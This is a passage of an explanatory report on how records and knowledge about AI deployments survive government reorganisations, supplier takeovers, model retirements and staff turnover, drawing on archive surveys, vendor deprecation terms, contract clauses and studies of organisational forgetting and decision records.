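Closures are the hardest case. In *Release of Checklist and Web Page to Support Agencies Undergoing Reorganizations* (2025), Fischer, then the US government's acting chief records officer at the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), told agencies that they must identify a successor for every discontinued function. Any surviving part of an agency is legally responsible for the agency's records, so a small remnant can inherit the files of programmes that none of its staff worked on. NARA's *Abridged Checklist to Support Agencies Undergoing Reorganizations or Other Major Changes* (2025)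 requires agencies to give the job of looking after the records to someone able to do it.

### The transfer procedure

The procedures in Britain, Australia and the United States overlap a good deal. Put together, they look like this:

1. The two organisations set up a joint team. Britain's National Archives wants it to include records managers, IT staff and security staff, with a budget that lasts until the transfer is complete.
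2. The team makes an inventory. NARA's *Checklist for Securing Federal Entity Records in Drawdown* sends staff to look through file shares, cloud storage, removable media, file rooms and desks. They note the dates, volume and file types of what they find, and how long they must keep it.
3. Both sides agree in writing who gets what. In Australia they must document decisions not to transfer records as well as decisions to transfer them.
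4. The old organisation hands over the records with the lists and metadata that people need to use them. The new one checks the delivery against the lists and keeps the original order and numbering.
5. The organisations name the successor and tell the national archives. American agencies must also assign contacts for later information requests.

A written record of a decision not to transfer a file is easy to overlook, but it can save a later inquirer weeks by showing that the file existed and who kept it. Keeping the original file numbers also helps people find records. If a renewed contract cites a pilot report by its old file number, a reader can follow the reference only if that number can still be used to find the report.

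After the changes that took effect on 13 May 2025, Australian agencies had 13 weeks to complete the whole reorganisation. The National Archives of Australia expects agencies to settle control of the records within a month of the government's revised orders. A month is long enough to check a list of files, but probably not to ask the people who made the files what each column means.

In the United States, NARA must normally give written approval for a transfer of records between agencies. eCFR's *Transfer of Records from the Custody of One Executive Agency to Another* (2009) requires the request to describe the records and their volume, who uses them and why, where they are and where they will go. The request must also justify the move and include each agency head's agreement, and all of this would be useful evidence ten years later.

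But agencies don't need approval to transfer records when a statute, an executive order or a presidential reorganisation plan requires the transfer, or when the records move within one department. These exceptions could cover some of the largest reorganisations, so agencies may produce the least paperwork about transfers when they move the most records. They still have to preserve the records.

All these steps begin after the decision to reorganise. Unlike the British nuclear rule on organisational change, they don't require anyone to check beforehand which systems depend on the people who will move.

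### Drives, mailboxes and accounts

People can read an electronic file only while they have the right software, storage and access. NARA therefore tells agencies to identify the contracts for their systems, such as Microsoft 365 or Amazon's cloud storage, and to make sure they stay funded. A manager who cancels a closed unit's subscription to save money may also lose the unit's records. Problems with access rights can be harder to notice. Folder permissions often name a team or individual accounts, so after a merger the new owner may be locked out while a former team member still has access.

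Under NARA's *Email and Electronic Messages Transfer Checklist and Instructions* (2025), American agencies treat the email of certain listed officials, mostly senior ones, as permanent and everyone else's as temporary. If another agency takes over a function, it also takes over both kinds of email. If no agency does, NARA may accept the permanent email early, while the closing agency manages the temporary email under its normal retention rules. NARA does not accept encrypted email, so somebody has to decrypt the messages while that is still possible.

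Under a rule like this, the city would permanently keep the head of housing's mailbox but not the district manager's, which is much more likely to contain emails describing the language problem. Twenty years later, an investigator might easily learn who accepted the risk but find little about what staff had known.

British ministers' offices have a stricter rule for handovers. When a function moves, The National Archives' *Private office* calls for immediate handover of the relevant records and a briefing for the new private secretary, the official who runs the minister's office. A minister who changes jobs should not keep official documents.

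Chat messages are harder to capture. One Australian agency said it held information in Microsoft Teams, WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram without proper controls. If some of those messages are on a former employee's own phone, a search of the agency's servers may not find them.

### What agencies report

The National Archives of Australia's *Check-up 2025 Whole-of-Government Summary Report* (2026) covers 175 agencies, which assessed their own record-keeping between September and December 2025. Seventeen of them (10%) had gained or lost functions or joined a new agency in the year to June. Six of the 17 had trouble with the volume of digital information they had to move, six had trouble with complex material such as large databases, and five had trouble negotiating with the other agency.

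Only two of the 17 agencies said they did not fully understand which information the change affected. The true number may be higher, because an agency can't easily report files it doesn't know exist. In a separate answer, one agency said it had inherited information stored on obsolete media without the hardware and software to read it.

A quarter of the 175 agencies had information that had become unusable before they were allowed to destroy it, up from 16% in 2022. Another 14% did not know whether they had any. Among the 43 agencies that gave reasons, 58% blamed obsolete file formats, and about half blamed missing hardware, missing software or decayed media.

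For deployment records, the survey's most worrying finding is that only 31% of the nearly 120 agencies that answered usually or always sent data dictionaries or similar metadata when they exchanged data with another agency. A data dictionary explains what each field in a dataset means. The housing department's spreadsheet would probably have arrived at the merged department with "adj." still unexplained.

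New Zealand's results are similar. Archives New Zealand's *Survey of public sector information management 2021/22* went to 226 organisations, and the published analysis covers 210 responses. Of the 190 organisations that had been through a change, 56% said they had guaranteed the integrity of the affected information every time, and 41% said they had sometimes done so. "Change" included moving to new software and closing a website, so these figures don't isolate the effect of restructuring.

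Thirty-nine of the 210 organisations definitely held digital information that they could not locate, retrieve or use, and another 91 possibly did. The most common reason was that staff had saved it in personal storage such as OneDrive. The second was too little metadata, and the third was obsolete formats.

The survey left out one of the country's largest restructurings. The district health boards, which had run public health services, ceased to exist on 30 June 2022. Archives New Zealand did not survey them or their successor, Health New Zealand, because the transfer of records and systems was still under way. Surveys like this one will tend to miss the most disrupted organisations, so the percentages may understate the problem.

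Archives New Zealand also sends auditors, who are less likely than an agency to overrate its record-keeping. In its *Report on the State of Government Recordkeeping 2022/2023*, only 17 of 79 organisations met the expected standard on at least half of the topics audited. None of the nine large organisations did. More than three-quarters of the better performers had dedicated records staff, compared with 39% of the weaker ones. Dedicated staff probably help, though a well-run organisation may also be more likely to hire them. Island Times' *Poor government records continue to hurt Pasifika, Chief Archivist warns* (July 2026) reported that most agencies were still below the standard. One ministry that had lacked clear information about some files in off-site storage in 2021 had improved substantially by March 2026.

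According to IDM's *Staff Cuts Threaten NZ Government Record-keeping Progress*, the number of records staff in New Zealand's public sector fell from 677 in 2022 to 573 in 2024. Both totals come from survey responses, so the fall may only reflect a smaller number of responses. Archives New Zealand's *Survey of public sector information management 2024* drew 174 responses, 36 fewer than the 2022 analysis covered, and the average number of records staff per responding organisation rose slightly, from about 3.2 to 3.3.

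Many organisations expected further cuts, and the archives themselves may now face some. In its *Statement on Proposed Restructure of the National Library of New Zealand* (2026), PHANZA, the country's association of professional historians, objects to a plan to remove six archivist posts and five posts for describing collections, and to shrink the digital preservation team. These staff would help an inquirer find and open a closed department's files.

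### Files and people

Pollitt worried about losing files as well as staff, while Corbett and colleagues put more trust in shared stories. In *Planning for machinery of government change*, Britain's National Archives asks organisations to pass on both files and knowledge, including knowledge that staff keep in personal folders or have never written down. It makes the joint team responsible for passing on informal knowledge, but offers little advice on how to do this beyond using staff directories and intranets.

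Corbett and colleagues' view fits transfers better than closures. If the district manager moves to the merged department, new colleagues can hear about the language problem from the manager before anyone has migrated the pilot spreadsheet. For the first few months, asking the manager may be the quickest way to find anything. If the city closes the repairs team instead, the manager and the colleagues who knew about the problem leave together, and the city is left with only the spreadsheet.

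Stark's argument that some forgetting is beneficial may well apply to the old department's office habits, but it is much less persuasive when what would be forgotten is a fault in a tool that is still ranking people's repair requests.

### The American reorganisations since 2025

Fischer sent agencies the reorganisation checklist on 25 September 2025, months after staff cuts had left the Internal Revenue Service struggling to explain its contracts. The IRS had been legally required to preserve the contracts throughout, but not to keep anyone who could interpret them.

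NARA's drawdown checklist would not have fixed the partial entries that the tax agency was accepting in its AI inventory either. The checklist involves records, legal, security, IT and contract staff, and a senior leader to secure resources, but not the risk owner of an AI system. Its records inventory groups records by type, date and retention period. An agency could therefore complete every item on the checklist and still have an AI system whose listed contacts have all left.

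The agency should eventually discover the vacancy in its annual update of the AI inventory, perhaps a year late, and would then enter a new name. It would be better to add two columns to the inventory before the reorganisation, one for where each system's decision records are and one for who will inherit the risk. The tax agency is only one case, so we can't tell from it how often other agencies lost track of their systems.

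The two kinds of inventory may be just as separate elsewhere. In the Australian survey, 87% of agencies used AI, but only 62% of the agencies using it consulted their records teams when they built it into business processes or decisions. In the other agencies using AI, the people responsible for moving the files in a reorganisation may not know that the system exists.

If people have already gone to court, an American rule helps by requiring agencies to keep any records under a legal hold accessible as well as intact, so they can't let the software needed to read them lapse.

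### Which documents survive best

The surveys covered where agencies stored information and what they could no longer use. They did not track individual documents through a reorganisation, so the overall order below, from best to worst survival, is inferred. The last column lists the measurements that support it.

| Document | Reason for its position | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approvals and contracts in a managed records system | They have a file number and a retention period, and the new owner can check them against a list | Inferred from the transfer procedures |
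| Senior officials' email | Permanent under American federal rules | Inferred from the rules |
| Test results and databases | The files may survive in formats that nobody can open | Obsolete formats measured as the main cause of unusable information in Australia; position inferred |
| Files on shared drives | Easy to copy, but often without an owner or an explanation | Measured as the most common uncontrolled store in Australia; position inferred |
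| Other staff's email | Temporary under American rules, and often kept only in the mailbox | Measured as the second most common uncontrolled store in Australia; position inferred |
| Files in personal cloud storage | Colleagues may lose access when the account closes | Measured as the main reason for inaccessible information in New Zealand; position inferred |
| Chat messages and notebooks | Often outside the records system, as some former Robodebt officials found when they needed their notes | Inferred |
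| Unwritten knowledge | Leaves with the person | Inferred |

The middle of the table is the least certain. Agencies may name shared drives most often just because they keep so much there, and a neglected drive can outlast a carefully managed database if somebody copies the whole drive.

The difference between records at the top and bottom of an organisation is better established, and it biases what an inquirer finds. Approvals and contracts mostly contain the case for a system, while doubts about it tend to be in junior staff's emails, personal folders and chats. Before the repairs team breaks up, the district manager could copy the pilot spreadsheet into the same file as the approval memo and add a sentence explaining the "adj." column.

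## What happens to records when the supplier or the model changes

The district manager can copy only the files the department holds. Other evidence about the repairs tool may be on computers belonging to the supplier, or to a company the department has never dealt with. Suppose the tool sends each repair request to a language model that a developer runs on its own servers, and the model returns an urgency score. The department then depends on both the supplier and the developer, but has a contract only with the supplier.

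Five events can cut the department off from evidence about the tool:

| Event | What the customer may no longer see | What it may no longer be able to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Contract end | Fault lists, test reports and logs on the supplier's platform | The whole tool |
| Takeover or renaming | Documents and contacts under the old name | Often nothing at first, then whatever the new owner drops |
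| Bankruptcy | Anything the liquidator does not pay to store | The whole tool, if the supplier hosted it |
| Silent model update | That anything changed, and when | The earlier version |
| Model retirement | The developer's advice on the old model, if it edits its web pages | The model, and any customised version of it |

The end of a contract is the easiest change to prepare for, because both sides know the date. Customers get less warning of a supplier's bankruptcy, and none when a supplier updates a model without telling them. The EU's AI Act leaves each member state to decide how to keep a bankrupt provider's documentation available.

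### Why nobody can retest a withdrawn model

A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers set during training. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and the customer only sends and receives text. Once the developer retires the model, the customer's requests return an error, and the customer has no copy to run.

In 2029, a tenant's lawyer might argue that the tool ranked a mould complaint too low in 2026 because the tenant wrote in poor English. The direct test would be to rewrite the complaint in fluent English, send both versions to the 2026 model several times and compare the scores. The department's logs contain the original complaint and its score, but no score for the rewritten version, which didn't exist when the logs were made.

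Testing the replacement model reveals little about how the old one behaved. The replacement might score a request equally in good and poor English because its developer fixed the weakness, or it might have a worse weakness of its own. The old logs can still be used to compare groups, such as by average wait for requests in good and poor English. But tenants who write poor English may also report different kinds of damage, so a gap between the averages is weaker evidence than a test of the old model with both versions of the same request.

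A silent update causes the same problem without an error message. Google Cloud offers short names for its models, called auto-updated aliases, which always point to the latest stable version. This saves maintenance work, but a department that recorded only the alias can't tell from its own files which version scored a complaint on a given day.

Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, instructions, thresholds or retrieved documents. This is a practitioner's observation without figures behind it, but it fits the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, in which automatic records mostly covered usage and performance. Using a fixed version name instead of an alias largely solves the problem, because the customer then gets a retirement notice instead of an unannounced change.

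### Retirement terms in December 2026

| Company | Minimum notice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in *Model deprecations* | 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon's Bedrock and Google's own service for Claude models set their own dates |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants | Preview models may get about 2 weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any period |
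| Google Cloud | Lists a retirement date, or an earliest possible date, for each version | Aliases move to the next version by themselves |

Anthropic sometimes gives little more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. On 23 November 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted one year from its release in August 2025. A council that signs a four-year contract for a tool built on models like these should expect the model to change several times before the contract ends.

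OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5 on 11 December, after six months' notice. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the stated minimum for generally available models, and its list of model withdrawals doesn't include a reason. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to negotiate this with its sales staff.

The date a model is withdrawn also depends on where the customer bought access. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists 23 August as the cut-off for existing customers. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but will offer it to software developers until April 2027. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer asked why one Google service listed an October 2026 retirement date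 for the model when another listed none. A register entry that names the model but not the platform is therefore too vague to show when the organisation lost access.

Anthropic emails the notice to customers actively using a model through its own service, and tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. If the repairs supplier holds the account, the email goes to the supplier, and the department may learn of the change only if its contract requires the supplier to pass the notice on.

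### What to save before the model goes

The notice period is the last chance to test the old model. Before it ends, the department needs to have saved:

- The exact version and the platform. This means the full identifier, including any date in it, and the dates between which the tool used that version.
- The settings. These include any control over randomness in the model's answers, and the score above which the tool marks a request as urgent.
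- The instructions. The tool sends a fixed text with each request, telling the model how to judge urgency, and may add reference documents. A change of one sentence can alter the scores.
- Test inputs and outputs. The department could take 100 past requests in poor English, write a fluent version of each, and run every pair five times. It should save each answer and not only the averages.
- The supplier's statement of the tool's limits, as it stood on that date.

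With these saved, the department could answer the tenant's lawyer fairly well. It still couldn't test the tenant's complaint, but it would have 100 similar pairs from the right model. OpenAI and Anthropic advise customers to test a replacement before switching, and the department could use the same requests for that test. Keeping the tool running on a new model is a deployment decision, so the comparison belongs in a new decision record with the name of the person who accepted the result.

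The department should keep all this outside the developer's tools. OpenAI gave customers almost six months to move their material before it shut down both its service for storing reusable instructions and its testing dashboard on 30 November 2026. A customer whose only copy of its instructions was still in the first service at shutdown would have lost the third item on the list, even though the model was still running.

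Settings can become unusable too. Anthropic removed three controls over randomness from the October 2026 version of its interface, which rejects any request that includes them. A note of the old setting is still good evidence of how the tool ran.

A saved copy of the supplier's statement is much safer than a link. Anthropic's retirement page has a dated history going back to September 2024, but the recommended replacement for Claude 1 in that month's entry is a model whose identifier carries the date 1 October 2025. So Anthropic evidently updates the recommendations in old entries. This helps anyone who still has to migrate, but a customer who switched in 2024 on Anthropic's advice can no longer use the page to show what that advice was.

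### Preserved weights and downloadable weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Its reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare.

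The main benefit for a customer is that retiring a model no longer destroys the evidence. Anthropic could in principle load the 2026 model in 2029 and run the lawyer's test, much as its researchers restarted models from old transcripts after the hacking incidents. A court might order this, or Anthropic might agree to it. Anthropic also hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

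Anthropic's promise to keep model weights gives the customer no right to use a retired model or to have Anthropic test it, and it would lapse if the company closed. The promise covers only the weights, so the customer still needs its own record of the settings and instructions. Without them, a rerun could give different scores. Anthropic also writes a report when it retires a model, including an interview with the model about its development and use, but this would do little to explain why a particular council chose the tool.

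Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If the repairs tool used such a model, the department could store the files along with the software that ran them, and test the tenant's complaint years later without asking anyone. It would need suitable hardware, which it could rent, and someone able to set it up. It should also store a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code computed from their contents, so it can show that nobody has altered them.

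Many customers use downloadable models through a hosting company without downloading them. DigitalOcean, one such company, gives 14 days' notice before withdrawing a model. A customer with no archive would then have to rely on the developer still publishing the same files. If the supplier had trained the model further on housing data, the public version would behave differently from the one in the tool, so the department would need the supplier's modified weights.

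### Cursor becomes Grok Build

The coding tool Cursor shows how quickly a register entry can go out of date after a takeover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, but it later extended that deadline. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, and OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December.

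An organisation that entered Cursor in its register in July would now find most of the entry wrong:

| Field | July 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Cursor | Grok Build |
| Supplier | Cursor | SpaceX |
| Basis for using OpenAI's models | OpenAI's contract with Cursor | OpenAI's new agreement with SpaceX |
| Software | The original application | A rewritten application |
| Name for calling it in Slack or GitHub | @Cursor | @Cursor until 7 December, then @Build |

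The fourth row matters most for known limitations. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes changes far beyond the name, including a rebuilt architecture for the tool's coding agents. According to *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026), a small team rewrote the application from scratch in a few weeks, mostly with the help of those agents, and the company says that existing features still work. That may be true, but a security review from July examined the old code. Correcting only the product's name in the record would make that review appear to cover the new application.

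The new name is also ambiguous. SpaceX already had a separate coding tool called Grok Build, which programmers ran by typing commands. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) explains that the brand now covers both, and that the older tool runs on Cursor's agent software. An auditor in 2030 who finds "Grok Build" in a memo from September 2026 will have to work out that it refers to the older tool. Searching the same files for "Grok Build" will also miss every document that mentions only Cursor.

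OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models from Cursor shows how little a customer's own contract can secure. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites a clause that gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI used the clause because it doubted that SpaceX would keep to the terms. Cursor's customers were not parties to that contract and had probably never seen it. They kept OpenAI's models in the end, but for three months they had to plan for a change that Cursor couldn't prevent.

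A register can accommodate these changes if it keeps old entries and adds new ones below them. Its entries for Cursor would need to show the former name, the date of each change, and which tests and approvals applied to which version.

### Contract clauses

Governments' preferred remedy is to write documentation and exit terms into the contract. In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI, the companion to M-25-21, directs agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor by including terms on knowledge transfer and on moving data and models elsewhere. It also calls for vendors to give notice before they add new AI features. When a contract closes, the agency should keep access to the resulting data and products in a usable format.

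These terms would help when a contract ends, and the notice of new features would catch some silent updates. They would help less when a model is retired, because a vendor that rents a model from another company has no model to hand over. The memorandum also leaves out common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, where staff can start using AI without anyone negotiating a contract for it.

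The European model clauses for public buyers of AI are voluntary, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Under the high-risk version, the supplier delivers technical documentation and instructions for use along with the system, and updates them during the contract. A buyer that files each update with its date will have a good history of the system's known limitations. The clauses form an annex and leave liability and intellectual property to the main contract, so a buyer has to negotiate separately for the right to keep using or testing the system after the contract ends.

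A right to see the supplier's fault log would fill an important gap, but the Post Office had that right over Fujitsu's known error log and did not use it. A better clause would require the supplier to deliver a copy at fixed points, such as every renewal and one month before any change of model, and would name the role that receives it. The department would then have a record of how the supplier understood the faults on each date, even if the supplier later overwrote the log. Suppliers may object that the log is a trade secret, but that argument is more plausible for the tool's instructions than for a list of its failures.

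### Escrow and component lists

Escrow protects customers if a supplier goes bankrupt or abandons its product. The supplier deposits its software with a third party, who releases it to the customer in either case. The deposit for ordinary software is mainly the source code, but for an AI system it would also have to include the weights, the instructions, the settings and enough of the surrounding software to run them.

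The customer won't know whether an escrow deposit works unless somebody builds the system from it. The supplier may also deposit the first version and none of the later ones. Worse, a supplier that uses another company's hosted model can't deposit weights it doesn't have, so once that model is retired, the customer would receive a program that only returns errors. Ordinary release conditions are also too narrow, because they depend on the supplier becoming insolvent, and a retirement or a takeover leaves it solvent. Escrow is probably worth the cost when the supplier owns its model or uses downloadable weights, and of little use otherwise.

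A component list, which sets out the parts of a software product, is much cheaper. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. If the repairs supplier provided a list with every update, the department could see which model the tool used in a given month and know which developer's retirement page to watch.

However, the list identifies the parts without describing how they behave, and an entry that gives only an alias doesn't identify the model. The list would also have blanks if the supplier couldn't get technical information from the model's developer, a problem Punzi and colleagues foresaw for recruitment systems.

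### Supplier models at American banks

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on models, SR 26-2, accepts that a bank might not receive the code, data or methodology behind a vendor's model. The bank should still develop an understanding of the model's design, development data and performance. It should also keep comparing the model's output with real-world results, a practice the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis.

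Comparing a tool's outputs with actual outcomes is useful because the customer can do it without the supplier's help. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The housing department could compare each urgency score with what the repair officer found at the property, and it would still have the results if the supplier went bankrupt. Those results would show how the tool performed on the requests it received, but not how it would have scored the same requests if they had been worded differently.

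The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI, the kind of AI that customers most often rent from a developer and lose at a few weeks' or months' notice. Its section on vendors also doesn't cover how to prepare for a vendor that disappears, which the 2011 guidance did.

### What buyers obtain in practice

Research on public purchasing suggests that many buyers never negotiate such terms. Brauneis and Goodman's requests for records failed partly because agencies had not obtained enough information from their contractors.

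In 2024 Nari Johnson and colleagues published interviews with 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven American cities. They found that purchasing rules written decades earlier largely determined which AI a city bought and who had power over it afterwards. Cities acquired some tools without the usual competitive tender, for example when the price was too low to require one. A city that buys a tool this way may accept the supplier's standard terms without negotiating, in which case model contract clauses don't help.

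The interviews convincingly explain how this happens, but 19 people in seven cities are too few to show how common it is. Cities that agree to discuss AI purchasing are also probably more attentive than most. Neither study counted how many contracts gave the buyer test reports, fault lists or a working copy of the system. A city could check its own contracts by choosing ten that cover AI and asking each supplier for the version in use on the day the city signed.

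## Measurements and experiments on lost knowledge and handover

Even if a city recovered all ten old versions, it would still need someone who knew why it had bought the tools. Researchers have tried to measure how fast organisations lose this knowledge, and whether written reasons or a structured handover help the next person. Almost none of them studied AI deployments. Their results come from shipyards, software teams and hospitals.

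### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

Economists usually describe organisational forgetting with one equation:

knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + new experience

Here λ (lambda) is the share of knowledge that the organisation retains from one month to the next, and new experience is usually measured by output, such as the number of ships a yard builds. If production stops, the organisation gains no experience and its knowledge shrinks by the same proportion every month:

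| λ | Left after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 54% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under steady production, knowledge levels off when each month's loss equals each month's gain. This happens at 1/(1 − λ) months' worth of output, which is four months' worth if λ is 0.75 and twenty if it is 0.95.

The figure of 0.75 comes from Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple's 1990 study of the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. In 2000 the economist Lanier Benkard estimated a λ of about 0.95 for Lockheed's production of the TriStar airliner.

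The shipyard estimate has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources from the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships each yard was building. When a yard switches to a more difficult ship, its hours per ship go up, which looks like forgetting in a simple model. Thompson found rates of forgetting that were much lower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero".

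A similar doubt applies to aircraft production. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* discusses Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They asked whether workers and managers forget when an assembly line slows down, or whether the slowdown disrupts the work in other ways. Either would raise the hours needed per plane, so the hours alone don't show which one happened.

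These studies measure productivity, so even a perfect estimate would do little to answer the three questions. A welder can get faster without knowing why the government chose the design, or slow down without forgetting the reason. Shipbuilders also renew their skills with every ship, whereas a department chooses a tool once and gets no further practice at remembering the choice. The table doesn't show that a housing department remembers 54% of its reasons after a year. If only the district manager knew about the language problem, the department would lose that knowledge all at once when the manager left.

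### What software teams lose when developers leave

Software projects allow a closer measurement, because their version control systems record who last changed each line of code. Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, used these records from Google's Chrome browser and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. They counted a file as abandoned once the people responsible for at least 90% of it had left. At Avaya, the median loss was 130 files a quarter and the mean was 209. They estimated an average loss of 797 files in the worst 5% of quarters.

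That last figure is uncertain, since the Avaya data covered only eight quarters and the worst 5% was estimated from a fitted curve. But Nassif and Robillard found the same pattern in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, which repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Linux and Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. Losses in the worst quarters ranged from about twice to more than eleven times the mean. An organisation that plans for its average rate of departures will therefore be badly prepared for a quarter in which a whole team leaves.

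Nassif and Robillard also found that in seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed in the software for two years or more without anyone deleting them or taking them over. In five projects, more than half did. This is probably the closest measured equivalent to an AI tool that keeps running after everyone who chose it has left.

When somebody did take over a file, it was usually an experienced colleague. Wilson (2021), reviewing the original study in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, reports that 81% of the developers who took over files at Avaya had been there for at least a year, compared with 54% at Chrome. The researchers tried to predict each successor from who else had worked on related files, and were right 34% to 48% of the time. A manager could use such a method to draw up a shortlist, but not to assign a risk owner.

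Wilson is right to have reservations about using changes to files as a measure of what people know, because someone who reviewed a file carefully may understand it without having changed a line. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) found that an average of 79% of files were at risk from turnover if only their authors counted as knowing them, and that the share fell when reviewers counted too. Earlier studies at Google and Microsoft found that reviewing code doubled the number of files a developer knew. A second reader for each deployment decision should help in the same way, provided the two people don't leave together.

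The damage from turnover is less certain. According to Nassif and Robillard, a 2015 study by Foucault and colleagues linked people joining and leaving open-source projects to lower software quality, but found no significant link for people moving within a project. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) revisits that study and notes that the five projects studied were all highly successful despite high turnover. Volunteers who come and go may have learned to write code that strangers can follow, and a council department has had less reason to develop that skill.

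None of these counts measure whether anyone still knows why the code was written the way it was. The best source on that is Robillard's *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, which is based on interviews with 27 developers and managers at three companies. Many of them had to guess what a former colleague had intended. They could see what the software did, but if a customer complained, they couldn't tell whether that behaviour was a fault or a choice.

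People who had only moved to another team were sometimes no more help than those who had left the company. One developer asked a colleague about a feature the colleague had helped to build, but he said he didn't remember it at all. At another company, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to a few hours a month. The developers were still there, but because they no longer used what they knew, they forgot the things they had never documented. Asking the district manager about the repairs tool is therefore a good plan in the first few months but not in the fifth year.

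Documents were often no help to these developers either. Some were out of date, some were on a server nobody could identify, and one company lost its training recordings when a departing employee cleaned up. A manager who had written notes on how to run a program later had to work out what they meant. Robillard looked for cases where knowledge had been lost, so the interviews can't show how often handovers go well.

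### Architecture decision records

Software teams can preserve the reasons for their choices in architecture decision records. Each record is a short text file about a single choice, such as which database to use, with its context, reasons and consequences. According to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), Michael Nygard introduced them as a lighter alternative to earlier, more detailed templates. A later project, MADR, offers both a minimal template and a comprehensive one.

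Teams usually keep these files in the same version control system as the code. This solves some of the problems Robillard's interviewees had, because anyone who can open the code can also find the reasons, and the system preserves each earlier wording with its date and author. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, instead of overwriting it as a clerk might overwrite the previous owner's name in a register.

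For a bought system, though, the code belongs to the supplier. The supplier's files might record why the repairs tool gives extra weight to the word "leak", but not why the city wanted a tool. Nygard's original headings also don't include the person who accepted the risk, and the author stored by the version control system may only be whoever typed the file. A council could use the format, keep the files with the contract and add a line for the name of the person who accepted the risk.

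People must also notice that they have made a decision before they can record it in the file. *GADR* (2026) describes how inexperienced developers choose a technology because they have used it before, a decision that can remain implicit even to the people discussing it. It also reports that practical barriers to adopting the records remain. Nobody thought of ending the housing department's manual check as a choice, so no template would have captured it.

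### Experiments with written reasons

*Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) describes the most useful experiment for a successor. Fifty master's students in Rome had to revise design decisions for a hospital management system after its requirements changed. In the scenario, the original designers had left and could not answer questions. Each student handled two decisions, one with the written reasons and one with only the outcome. The students then reconsidered all their decisions in teams of five.

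| | With written reasons | With the outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Minutes per decision, individuals | 11 | 10 |
| Correct results, teams | 67% | 11% |
| Minutes, teams | 17 | 19 |

Both differences in correctness were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The large difference in the team figures comes from only nine teams, with six correct results against one. Each team result also combined five linked decisions. If all five had to be right, five people working separately, each with a 64% chance of being right, would succeed about 11% of the time (0.64⁵). On that reading, discussion did not improve the results of teams that lacked the reasons.

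These results are hard to take at face value because of how Falessi and colleagues defined a correct answer. They counted an option as correct if participants chose it most often, and in every case this was also the option the researchers themselves judged most useful. If the documents steered readers towards one option, that would have helped to make it the "correct" one.

The documents were also unusually well suited to the task. They scored how important each goal was and how well each option met it, and a designer could multiply the scores and add them up. Suppose the housing department had compared two options in this way:

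| Option | Speed | Fairness to tenants with poor English | Total if speed counts double | Total if fairness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Tool plus a manual check | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

A new head of housing who cared more about fairness could recalculate the totals and see that the choice had changed, without asking anybody. Few approval memos are this helpful, and one that gives only "efficiency" as its reason would probably produce a much smaller benefit. The participants had also received eleven hours of training.

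In the final training session, students took an average of only 17 minutes to document a decision from scratch and three minutes to update it. This would take longer in a real deployment, because people who disagree about the scores would have to agree on them.

Falessi and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which 17 people from industry and universities worked out how to change two complex embedded systems. Those with a document explaining the design worked faster and more accurately on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive. The researchers had the document written after the design was finished, which is mildly encouraging for organisations that have to reconstruct the reasons for their decisions while the designers are still around.

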